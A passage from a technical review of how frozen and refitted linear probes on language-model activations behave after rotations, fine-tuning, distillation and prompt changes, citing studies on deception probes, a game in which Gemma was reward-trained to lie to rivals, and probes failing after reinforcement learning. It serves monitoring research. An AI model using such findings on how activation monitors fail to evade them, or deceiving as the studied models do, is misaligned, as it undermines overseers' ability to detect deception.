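In the Qwen row, the old probe did better than the new one. This can happen because Tsatsos trained both probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another from different sources. Refitting is meant to find the best probe for the training prompts, which need not be the best for the test prompts. R estimates decodability only for the kind of examples that the probe was trained on.

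Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their comparison does not separate loss caused by the representation rotating to a new direction from loss caused by missing information. So the gap does not necessarily measure the effect of rotation, and the change in R does not necessarily measure the effect of missing information. A small example shows when we can use F and R to distinguish the two causes.

### Shifts, rescalings and rotations in two dimensions

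Suppose a model has only two activations. Their values are normally distributed around (1, 0) for true sentences and around (−1, 0) for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe has weights *w* = (1, 0) and constant *b* = 0, so its score is the first activation. It labels a sentence true if the score is above zero.

The average scores of the two classes are 2 standard deviations apart, a distance known as *d*′. The score of a random true example minus that of a random false one has mean *d*′ and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d*′ = 2 this gives 0.921.

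Except in the last row, the table shows what happens to the frozen and refitted probes when an intervention changes every activation in the same way. In the last row, the clouds move closer together, to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), without becoming narrower.

| Change | F (AUROC) | R (AUROC) | Frozen probe's accuracy at threshold 0 | Distance between average frozen scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 0.921 | 84% | 2 |
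| Add (−2, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 58% | 2 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 84% | 6 |
| Rotate by 60° | 0.760 | 0.921 | 69% | 1 |
| Clouds move closer | 0.760 | 0.760 | 69% | 1 |

Adding (−2, 0) lowers every score by 2. As in the earlier six-sentence example, the AUROC doesn't change but the threshold no longer fits, so the share of true sentences that the frozen probe labels as true falls from 84% to 16%. A refitted probe corrects for the shift by setting *b* to 2. A researcher who pooled sentences from both conditions would also get a worse AUROC, because true sentences after the shift score the same on average as false ones before it. Adding (0, 3) instead wouldn't change the scores, since they don't depend on the second activation.

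*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result. Fine-tuning against a frozen harmfulness probe moved the scores of both harmful and harmless answers below the probe's threshold, but the best new probe on one of the models had an AUROC of 0.88 both before and after fine-tuning. If only the threshold is wrong, a researcher can correct it without changing the weights, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) does using only harmless prompts.

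Multiplying the activations by 3 triples both the distance between the average scores and the spread within each class, so the sentences are no easier to tell apart. The frozen probe's accuracy stays the same only because its threshold is zero. With a threshold of 1, the share of false sentences labelled true would rise from 2.3% to 9.1%. A refitted probe can compensate with weights a third as large, but most software penalises large weights, so even R can change a little unless the researcher standardises the activations.

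Rotation by an angle θ multiplies the separation that the frozen probe measures by cos θ. At 60° the separation halves, so *d*′ falls to 1 and F to 0.760. F is 0.5 at 90° and 0.079 at 180°, where the frozen probe ranks almost every pair backwards. A probe refitted after the rotation has an F of 0.921 at every angle.

In a real model, where activations have thousands of dimensions, the angle is a poor guide to how much separation an old probe loses. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30° to 35°. The cosine rule predicts that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new probe, but they kept 88% to 98%. Some of the movement may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models.

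The last two rows of the table have the same F and differ only in R. A new probe recovers everything after the rotation, but no more than the frozen one after the clouds move together. In these two cases the identity does separate rotation from loss.

It fails when the property has more than one copy. Suppose two activations each separate the classes by 2 standard deviations, with independent noise, and the probe adds them together. Its *d*′ is 2.83 and its AUROC is 0.977. An intervention then replaces the first activation with pure noise and leaves the second alone. The frozen probe still adds the two, and its AUROC falls to 0.841. A refitted probe gives the first activation no weight and reaches 0.921. The identity gives −0.136 = −0.056 − 0.080, so the gap accounts for more than half of the fall, even though the surviving signal has not moved. The proportions are similar in the coding experiment,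 so its gap of 0.078 could come from rotation, a damaged copy of the information, or both. The fall in R is also ambiguous, because the information may have moved into a form that linear probes can't read, like the four points that needed multiplication.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives some direct evidence that rotation doesn't explain the whole gap. In small models trained on invented stories, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, while a more flexible linear mapping with an added constant recovered all of it.

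The sizes of the two parts also depend on the scale. AUROC is compressed near 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 corresponds to a drop of 0.63 in *d*′, while a fall from 0.75 to 0.73 corresponds to a drop of only 0.09. *d*′ is often the better unit for comparing models or layers that start at different levels. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses it to measure how much a probe's performance drops when the probe is transferred between a base model and its post-trained version.

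### Which claims need which probe?

To claim that information is gone is to claim that it can no longer be decoded, so testing the claim requires a refitted probe (R). Dingeto trained a small language model with extra output layers that kept certain words easy to decode, then continued the training without those layers. The AUROC of new probes fitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.98 to 0.79 within 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77 for a model that never had the extra layers. This is good evidence that linear decodability was lost. The near-chance results from frozen probes in the story models were not evidence of such a loss, since the information was still there. Showing that an ablation has erased a property requires a refitted probe for the same reason.

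But a change in R may not reflect a change in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cautions that refitting mixes changes in the activations with changes in the fitted probe, and recommends reporting results from a frozen probe alongside those from the refitted ones.

The claim "the monitor still works" requires F, because the people who run a monitor use the probe they already have. It also requires their existing threshold, because the shift in the example left the AUROC at 0.921 while the probe missed 84% of true sentences at that threshold. Even with a new threshold, a small fall in AUROC can matter. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes that detect high-stakes situations after a range of model updates. The probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by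 a median of 12 percentage points.

The claim that "the model represents this more strongly" is harder to support. A refitted probe can't support it, because every refit sets its own zero and unit. A frozen probe keeps its weights fixed, but the activations can still change scale. Suppose the distance between the average scores of true and false sentences rises from 2 to 3. If the spread within each class is still 1, the AUROC rises from 0.921 to 0.983 and the model does separate the classes better. If the spread has risen to 1.5, the AUROC is still 0.921 and the activations have only become larger.

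The same problem affects any linear score, because *w*·*h* is the length of *w* times the length of *h* times the cosine of the angle between them. In image classifiers that score concepts such as a bird's features, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that length influenced the scores more than the angle did. But for language models, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that setting every activation vector to the same length barely affected probe accuracy, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. These results are compatible, since length can make a score large without helping to separate the classes. A larger raw score is therefore weak evidence of a stronger representation, especially across models of different sizes, because activation vectors grow longer in larger models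 (*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, 2026).

A researcher who wants to claim greater strength therefore needs both F and evidence that its scale did not change. One check is the spread within each class. Another is to apply frozen probes for unrelated properties, such as the length or language of the sentence, as anchors. If the anchor scores have also stretched by half, the activations have probably grown as a whole. If only the truth scores have stretched, the claim is more plausible, provided there was no reason to expect the intervention to change the anchors too. If the frozen scores fall, the researcher also needs to check whether the direction has changed, because in the example a rotation of 60° halved the distance between the averages while the model separated true from false as well as before.

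## When does refitting a probe create a difference that is not in the model?

Many directions in activation space can separate the same training examples, and fitting a probe picks one of them. If two properties always occur together in those examples, a probe can track either one and still classify every example correctly. A slight change in the activations may then cause the next fit to track the other property, so the refitted score R drops sharply even though the model distinguishes true from false as well as before. Jayabahu built a game that shows an extreme case of this.

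### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers in a two-letter code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

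| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials, which is the obvious choice if nobody has yet caught the model lying. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on those trials, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which property it follows.

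They come apart on rival trials. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

A_truth = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials where the bit is 0, so the two scores swap places:

A_answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

One of the scores is higher or they are equal, so the probabilities sum to one and A_truth + A_answer = 1. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and any layer. A truth AUROC near zero is the same result as a nearly perfect AUROC for the prescribed answer, and does not by itself show that the model is concealing information.

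Jayabahu used rewards for playing the game to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so a linear probe could still recover the bit.

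The mixed probes had about 700 training trials and the ally-only probes about 350, which confounds the comparison. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from separating the two labels. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because a probe with too little data tends to score near 0.5, whereas a score of 0.006 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

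Aliasing doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The ally labels don't determine how a probe behaves on rival trials, so its behavior there depends on the activations and the fitting method.

### Fourteen prompts and one set of weights

Jayabahu's second experiment tested 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, without training the model. Under the mildest wording, the model was told to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and under the strictest, to lie on every rival request. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a default wording and froze it. For each of the other 14 wordings, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on that wording's ally trials, then scored the frozen probe and the new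 one on the same held-out rival trials.

| AUROC on rival trials | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the 14 wordings | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Strictest wording | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Median difference between wordings with similar deception rates | 0.335 | 0.025 |

Under the strictest wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation does not favor either one. The refitted probe scored 1.000 under a slightly milder wording, which already told the model always to lie to rivals and never to reveal the value. Its score fell to 0.080 when the wording also demanded no exceptions. The last row compares pairs of wordings under which the model's rates of deceiving rivals were within 5 percentage points of each other. It covers 12 pairs for the refitted probes and 10 for the frozen probe, because the frozen probe has no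 score of its own under the default wording.

A small calculation suggests how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, one for the true bit and one for the prescribed answer. Each is +1 or −1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them.

| Weight on the true bit | Weight on the prescribed answer | AUROC on ally trials | AUROC on rival trials |
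|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.025 |

The two numbers shift the probe's score in the same direction on ally trials, so the probe ranks perfectly with any of these weights, but on rival trials they shift it in opposite directions and the one with the larger weight determines the ranking. Fitting tends to give more weight to whichever number is larger or less noisy, so a prompt that made the prescribed answer slightly more prominent could reverse the refitted score without changing the number for the true bit. Jayabahu has not shown that the strictest wording had this effect, but the pattern is consistent with it.

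One decoder can recover the bit under all 14 prompts, so the 0.080 obtained by refitting can't mean that the truth was lost. But the experiment doesn't show that the prompts left the model's processing unchanged. Although the weights were identical, the final-layer activations differed from those under the default wording by an average of 36% of their length on rival trials and 24% on ally trials.

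It is unclear how far this result extends beyond the game. The answers are single tokens and the prompt states the bit, so a probe may be picking up a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which counts against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably. Jayabahu did not keep the exact examples used for the frozen probe, or test whether another reference wording or fitting method would give the same result. Freezing is also not always safer. In another test in the same paper, the frozen probe fell below chance while refitted probes recovered the bit.

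### How much depends on the prompts used for fitting?

Larger sweeps of probe settings show that the fitting data can matter more than anything else about the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a common design for deception probes. They insert a factual statement as the model's reply, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive, and train the probe to tell from the activations which prompt was used. The standard version leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

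They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens whose activations they averaged, and the layer. They scored every probe on the same validation data, then used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in scores among these factors. They repeated the sweep on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Share of the variance in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
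| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Within each sweep, the model and the test answers were the same for every probe, so all of this variance comes from the probes, and it can be large. On one test set, in which the model has an incentive to lie about things it knows, the default prompt pair gave an AUROC of 0.374 and a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the second pair after seeing the results, which biases its score upward. Still, a researcher who used the first pair before fine-tuning and the second pair afterward could report a large improvement even if fine-tuning had not changed the model.

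Natarajan and colleagues think the prompts matter so much because each pair picks out a different kind of deceptive intent. If so, changing the prompts changes what the probe measures, which is a worse problem for a comparison than added noise.

Each factor's percentage share depends on how widely that factor varied. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, while the sweep on Gemma tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. A wider range of layers can make a large difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the general selection rule chose layer 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for one deception probe, which scored 0.505 on one of the test sets. The same recipe at layer 36 scored 0.956.

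### Quieter forms of refitting

A researcher can keep a probe's weights and training data fixed and still refit another part of the instrument, probably most often the choice of layer. Many researchers fit a probe at each layer and report the best one. If they pick the best layer separately in each condition, they may be comparing different layers.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook prose and tested them on the same facts rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual chat. They chose the best layer separately for each style, and AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. For questions from Indian medical entrance exams, they kept the layer that had been best on textbook prose, and AUROC fell by 0.21. Part of the difference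 between the two drops could come from how they chose the layer.

Choosing a layer separately for each style hides any drop in performance that a monitor fixed at one layer would suffer if the signal moved to another layer. Choosing the layer on textbook prose includes that drop, but may also overstate the gap between styles, because the chosen layer scores best on textbook prose partly by chance.

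Reporting the best layer's score inflates it, and the inflation grows with the number of layers. If 16 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each estimate had an independent error of 0.02, the best of them would score 0.835 on average. The best of 32 would score 0.841. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, after a preliminary version had picked from more layers in deeper models. It corrected for this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

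Reselecting the layer sometimes makes little difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the fixed layer came within 0.006 AUROC of the best one for three concepts in three models. But *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 points on the harder data, and it recommends scanning the layers of each model. That makes sense for finding a good probe, but in a before-and-after comparison it adds a difference that the researcher has to account for. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and almost perfectly backwards at the last layer, so the choice of layer alone determines whether the truth seems to have vanished.

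Regularisation penalises large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise. Tuning its strength separately in each condition is another form of refitting, but using the same strength everywhere can also bias the comparison, because a fixed training recipe may suit one condition better than another. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, found this in models of brain recordings. With a fixed recipe, they measured two gains of nearly 21 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. Both shrank when they tuned every condition's probe with the same search over 30 settings and trained it for much longer. When estimating R, it is therefore fairer to give each condition the same search than the same settings. The choice matters less when the probe is already close to its best. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared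 a fixed setting with settings tuned on separate data and found that AUROC differed by 0.005 in one model and 0.026 in another, less than the variation between test folds.

Recomputing the standardisation in each condition can create a shift as well as hide one. Take the earlier example, in which true sentences score 1 on average and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1. When half the sentences are true, the overall average is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. If 80% of the sentences in the second condition are true, the average is 0.6, and subtracting it lowers every score by 0.6. At a threshold of zero, the probe then classifies 66% of true sentences as true instead of 84%, although the model has not changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) finds restandardisation valid only when the new reference prompts contain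 the same mix of classes as the old ones.

Resetting the threshold can hide a real change. Shire and Kim set a threshold at which a probe for harmful prompts wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones, then applied the same probe and threshold to updated models. In the worst case, the probe flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006. A researcher who reset the threshold in each condition to keep the false-positive rate at 1% would report the same rate before and after, and might conclude that the update had no effect.

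The opposite mistake shows up in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests whether a video model's activations reveal that it has seen enough to answer a question. On one task, refitting only the threshold on eight videos raised accuracy from 0.576 to 0.728. The new threshold had mostly adjusted to how common each label was. The right label was "not ready" in 73% of cases, so always giving that label would have scored 0.727.

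### Refitting when nothing has changed

A researcher can estimate how much refitting alone changes the score by refitting the probe several times in one condition, without changing the model. If those scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between single refits in two conditions has a standard deviation of about √2 × *s* even when the intervention does nothing. With *s* = 0.02 that is 0.028, so a drop of 0.05 between two single refits would be weak evidence of an effect. Averaging five refits in each condition reduces the standard deviation to 0.013, which makes the same drop hard to explain by chance.

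The repeats have to vary everything that the real comparison varies. Changing only the random seed is often useless, because standard penalised logistic regression has a single best solution and reaches practically the same weights from any starting point. The researcher needs to draw new training examples for each repeat and, if the study chooses a layer or a penalty in each condition, make that choice again.

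Refitting a probe on a fixed model can change its score, and published estimates of this variation differ widely. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), refitting a linear probe six to ten times with new held-out splits moved its score by at most 0.0007. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) fits every main probe three times on new subsets of the training data and finds a typical standard deviation of about 0.75 accuracy points, with a maximum of 3.5. The spread can grow when the test data differ from the training data. For one probe in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which uses a different measure from AUROC, the spread reached 0.10 on an unfamiliar task and fell to 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. An estimate taken from another paper or measured on easier test data is therefore of little use.

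In Jayabahu's results for one model prompted to deceive, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 on rival trials with three random seeds. Someone who ran only the first seed would have found a clear reversal.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover this variation. Researchers usually compute one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test examples with replacement and rescoring the same fitted probe each time. Jayabahu did this for a probe that detects whether a prompt contains an instruction to deceive. The first run, with 300 trials, gave an AUROC of 0.965 and an interval from 0.948 to 0.978. Two larger runs gave 0.849 and 0.897, both well below that interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar point about subtracting the results of two separately trained models, and adds the variance between training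 runs to its intervals.

Repeated refits measure random variation, so they can miss aliasing, which is not random. Fitting a probe on ally trials under the strictest wording involves the same ambiguity every time, and each fit might resolve it in the same way, giving low scores with little spread. A researcher can check for this by scoring the probe fitted in the new condition on data from the reference condition. In the prompt experiment, this would mean scoring the strictest wording's probe on rival trials under the default wording. A score near 0.08 there too would indicate that the fit caused the low score, while a score near 1 would mean that the change in the activations had contributed to it.

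## When does a frozen probe stop working, and can it be adapted without a full refit?

Freezing a probe prevents the false differences that refitting can create, but the frozen probe keeps any flaws from its training examples. If the property always occurred with something else in those examples, a new task or further training can separate the two. The probe's score then falls even though the property is as easy to decode as before.

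### New tasks and new prompts

In the main version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, while in the harder version the model has to infer it. For example, one prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and sets the bit to 1 if P has fewer than Q. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both ally and rival trials in the main version, unchanged, to the harder one. On the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

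The old probes may have read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt, which the harder version doesn't contain. Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows more directly how a probe can track the wrong feature. Its training prompts all used the rule "greater", so the bit was 1 whenever the first quantity was larger. On prompts with the opposite rule, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, while a new probe scored 1.000. The frozen probe had learned to detect which quantity was larger, which always gives the wrong bit under the opposite rule.

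More varied training examples help. Jayabahu also fitted a probe on two of the four prompt templates, using both rules, and tested it on the other two. At layer 28 it scored 0.984, compared with 1.000 on new examples from the templates it was fitted on, a gap of 0.016. At layer 20 the gap was 0.285, so freezing the probe could look safe or unworkable depending on the layer tested.

A change in prompt length can make a frozen probe perform worse. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained probes under one prompt and scored them with F1, a measure that falls when a probe misses labels or assigns wrong ones. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt and 0.16 to 0.73 under a prompt adapted to the task. But padding of the same length lowered the scores in a similar way, so the drop is not good evidence that the adaptation changed how the model represents the labels.

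### Updates to the model

Duan tested frozen probes for four properties in two models, at six layers and after twelve kinds of update. With five probes for each setting, this gave 2,520 usable comparisons. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, it fell by that much in 43% of comparisons. When the fine-tuning started from a quantised model, the figure was 54%.

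The frequency of these drops also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal information showed such a drop, but only 8% of those for requests that a model should refuse. In the 42 cases where Duan trained new probes, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the models' activations.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tsatsos, whose frozen probes lost almost no performance after distillation, a much heavier intervention. The property being probed may explain part of the difference. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests with similar wording, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. A researcher who tested only on XSTest could wrongly conclude that freezing is safe in general.

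The token at which the probe reads the activations may explain more. Laubrock's *Represented but misread* compared the base and final versions of six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, and one each of Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The probes had to distinguish human-written from AI-generated German texts in three collections (student chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries). Each prompt contained a text and asked the model who had written it.

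At every layer, Laubrock trained probes on each version of the model and tested them on the other. One set of probes used the average activation over the text, and another used the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The table shows the drop in *d*′ compared with probes trained and tested on the same version.

| Where the probe reads | Average loss in *d*′ | AUROC of a probe that starts at 0.96 |
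|---|---|---|
| The text, at any depth | At most 0.15 | At least 0.95 |
| The last token, upper third of the layers | 0.7 to 1.9 | 0.90 to 0.66 |

The last column converts the losses for a probe with a *d*′ of 2.5. The result for the text is less certain than it looks, because many probes on the articles and summaries had already reached the highest *d*′ that the number of texts allows, so a small loss wouldn't show. A loss could show more easily on the chat messages, where the largest for any model was 0.16. Laubrock froze the probe's direction but standardised each version's activations separately, which removes uniform shifts. Those shifts could make a monitor with a fixed threshold do worse than the test suggests.

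At the last token, some of the information became harder to decode. In four of the six models, new probes did worse after post-training on at least one collection, by as much as 0.90 in *d*′. Adjusting the old probe therefore cannot repair this part of the problem.

Laubrock also found the difference between the text and the later tokens without using probes. The base version of Apertus judged the textbook summaries with a *d*′ of 0.43, and the fine-tuned version with a *d*′ of −0.04. When Laubrock copied the base model's middle-layer activations into the fine-tuned model only at the tokens after the text, the fine-tuned model's *d*′ rose to 0.41. Copying them at the text gave a *d*′ of −0.11. In lower layers, activations at the text accounted for part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

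This fits the contrast between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the bare request. But nobody has compared the two positions on the same models and properties, so this explanation is still a guess.

Probes can also fail badly after reinforcement learning. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on coding tasks with rewards that didn't depend on any probe. According to Jayabahu, the average AUROC of deception probes outside the coding domain fell to 0.376, while probes within the domain still worked. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the results varied widely.

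It is unclear from Jayabahu's summary whether Taufeeque's team froze these probes before the reinforcement learning or retrained them afterwards, and the meaning of 0.376 depends on which they did. Activations that moved during training could explain the figure if the probes were frozen. If the team retrained them, it would mean that a probe fitted on other kinds of deception no longer generalizes to the test cases. The models may still represent deception in either case.

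### Carrying the old probe through a map

If fine-tuning moves all activations in the same way, a researcher can estimate the movement, undo it and keep the old probe. The estimate needs only ordinary, unlabeled sentences. The researcher runs each sentence through both models and fits a map from the new model's activation *h*₁ to the base model's activation *h*₀. The old probe then scores the mapped activations.

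An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, can rotate or mirror the activations but can't stretch them. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the two models' average activations on the neutral sentences. The researcher finds the orthogonal matrix *Q* for which *Q*(*h*₁ − μ₁) is closest to *h*₀ − μ₀ in total squared distance. Substituting this into the old score *w*·*h*₀ + *b* gives a probe for the new model with weights *Q*ᵀ*w* and constant

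*b* + *w*·μ₀ − (*Q*ᵀ*w*)·μ₁.

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses the same correction and stresses that the weights and the constant must be mapped together. Mapping only the weights would leave the AUROC unchanged but could make the threshold wrong.

An affine map, *h*₀ ≈ *Ah*₁ + *a*, allows any matrix *A*, so it can also stretch or mix the activations. The carried probe has weights *A*ᵀ*w* and constant *b* + *w*·*a*. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains, a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour follows a different rule. Carrying that direction over requires a map from the old model to the new one, while carrying a probe over requires a map from the new model to the old one. Both rules give the same vector for an orthogonal map, so using the wrong rule only changes the result with less restricted maps.

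For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the orthogonal map has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 free parameters for the rotation and 4,096 for the shift, or about 8.4 million. The affine map has 4,096² + 4,096, or about 16.8 million. A refitted linear probe has only 4,097, so in this sense both maps are far more flexible than the refit they replace. Either could rotate the old weights to any direction. The data limits them, because the researcher fits the map to match whole activations without using labels for which sentences are true. A carried probe therefore can't switch to a different property that happens to match the labels, as a probe refitted on ally trials can.

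The earlier two-dimensional examples show what each map can hide. In the first three rows, the probe reads only the first activation, and its AUROC before the intervention is 0.921. In the last row, the probe adds two noisy copies of the truth, and its AUROC before the intervention is 0.977. The calculation assumes unlimited neutral text, half of it true.

| What the intervention does | Frozen | Orthogonal map | Affine map | Refitted |
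|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the activations by 60° | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Adds twice the second activation to the first | 0.736 | 0.802 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Moves the true and false clouds closer together | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Replaces one of two copies with noise | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

An affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations, so it can't outperform the best refitted probe. That is why neither map repairs the third row, where some of the information is gone.

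In the last row, the intervention destroyed half of the original signal, yet both maps bring the probe close to the refitted score because they learn to rely on the surviving copy. So we can't conclude that an intervention only moved the representation around just because a map improves the probe's score.

An affine map can also hide a change in scale. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks both the gap between true and false sentences and the spread within each class to a hundredth of their original size. The AUROC stays the same, and the affine map restores the gap, so the carried scores look unchanged. But the model's later layers may now receive a signal too weak to use. An orthogonal map would show the shrinkage in the scores because it preserves every length and angle, as *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) proves.

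### Does this work on real models?

A frozen probe can often be adapted without a full refit when one model descends from the other. In Dingeto's small models, an affine map fully restored the old probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered half of the lost probe performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing the activations along only about 16 to 64 directions, a small number compared with their full dimensionality.

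Duan tried the same kind of repair on 216 combinations of model, property, update and layer. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and a map fitted without labels was enough in the other 111. Duan's standard for success was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or rose above 0.70. The scores are more convincing. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of sentences made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching each sentence with itself.

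A single map can work partly because fine-tuning seems to move many directions at once. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". During distillation, these directions rotated about as much as the direction for harmful requests. If the fine-tuning had affected only harmfulness, neutral sentences would have contained little information about the change.

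Transferring a probe between unrelated models is a harder test. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using affine maps fitted on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own AUROC above chance, but only 65% to 79% of its *d*′.

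Some of that loss probably comes from the map. It explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes. Wikipedia sentences vary little in sentiment, so they provide little data for fitting the map along the sentiment direction. It would make sense to fit the map on unlabelled text that resembles the test data but shares no examples with it.

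### Probes made of a few activations

Leask and Al Moubayed avoid tying a probe to one model's coordinates by writing its direction as a weighted sum of activations. They used as few as ten activations without losing performance, and they report that these probes are invariant to affine changes of the activation space.

Suppose *w* = *c*₁*h*₁ + … + *c*₁₀*h*₁₀, where the *h*s here are the base model's activations for ten chosen sentences and the weights *c* add up to zero. If fine-tuning turns every activation *h* into *Ah* + *a*, the same weighted sum of the new activations is *Aw*, so the direction changes by the same linear map *A* as the activations. The researcher can therefore update the direction by running ten sentences through the new model instead of estimating millions of parameters.

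How the probe turns this direction into a score still matters. After a rotation, the dot product with *Aw* ranks sentences as before, but after a stretch the ranking may change. Leask and Al Moubayed find that simple transformations partly explain why some probes transfer badly from a base model to a fine-tuned one, and that the structure of the activations changes less than other methods suggest.

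### Lenses, autoencoders and crosscoders

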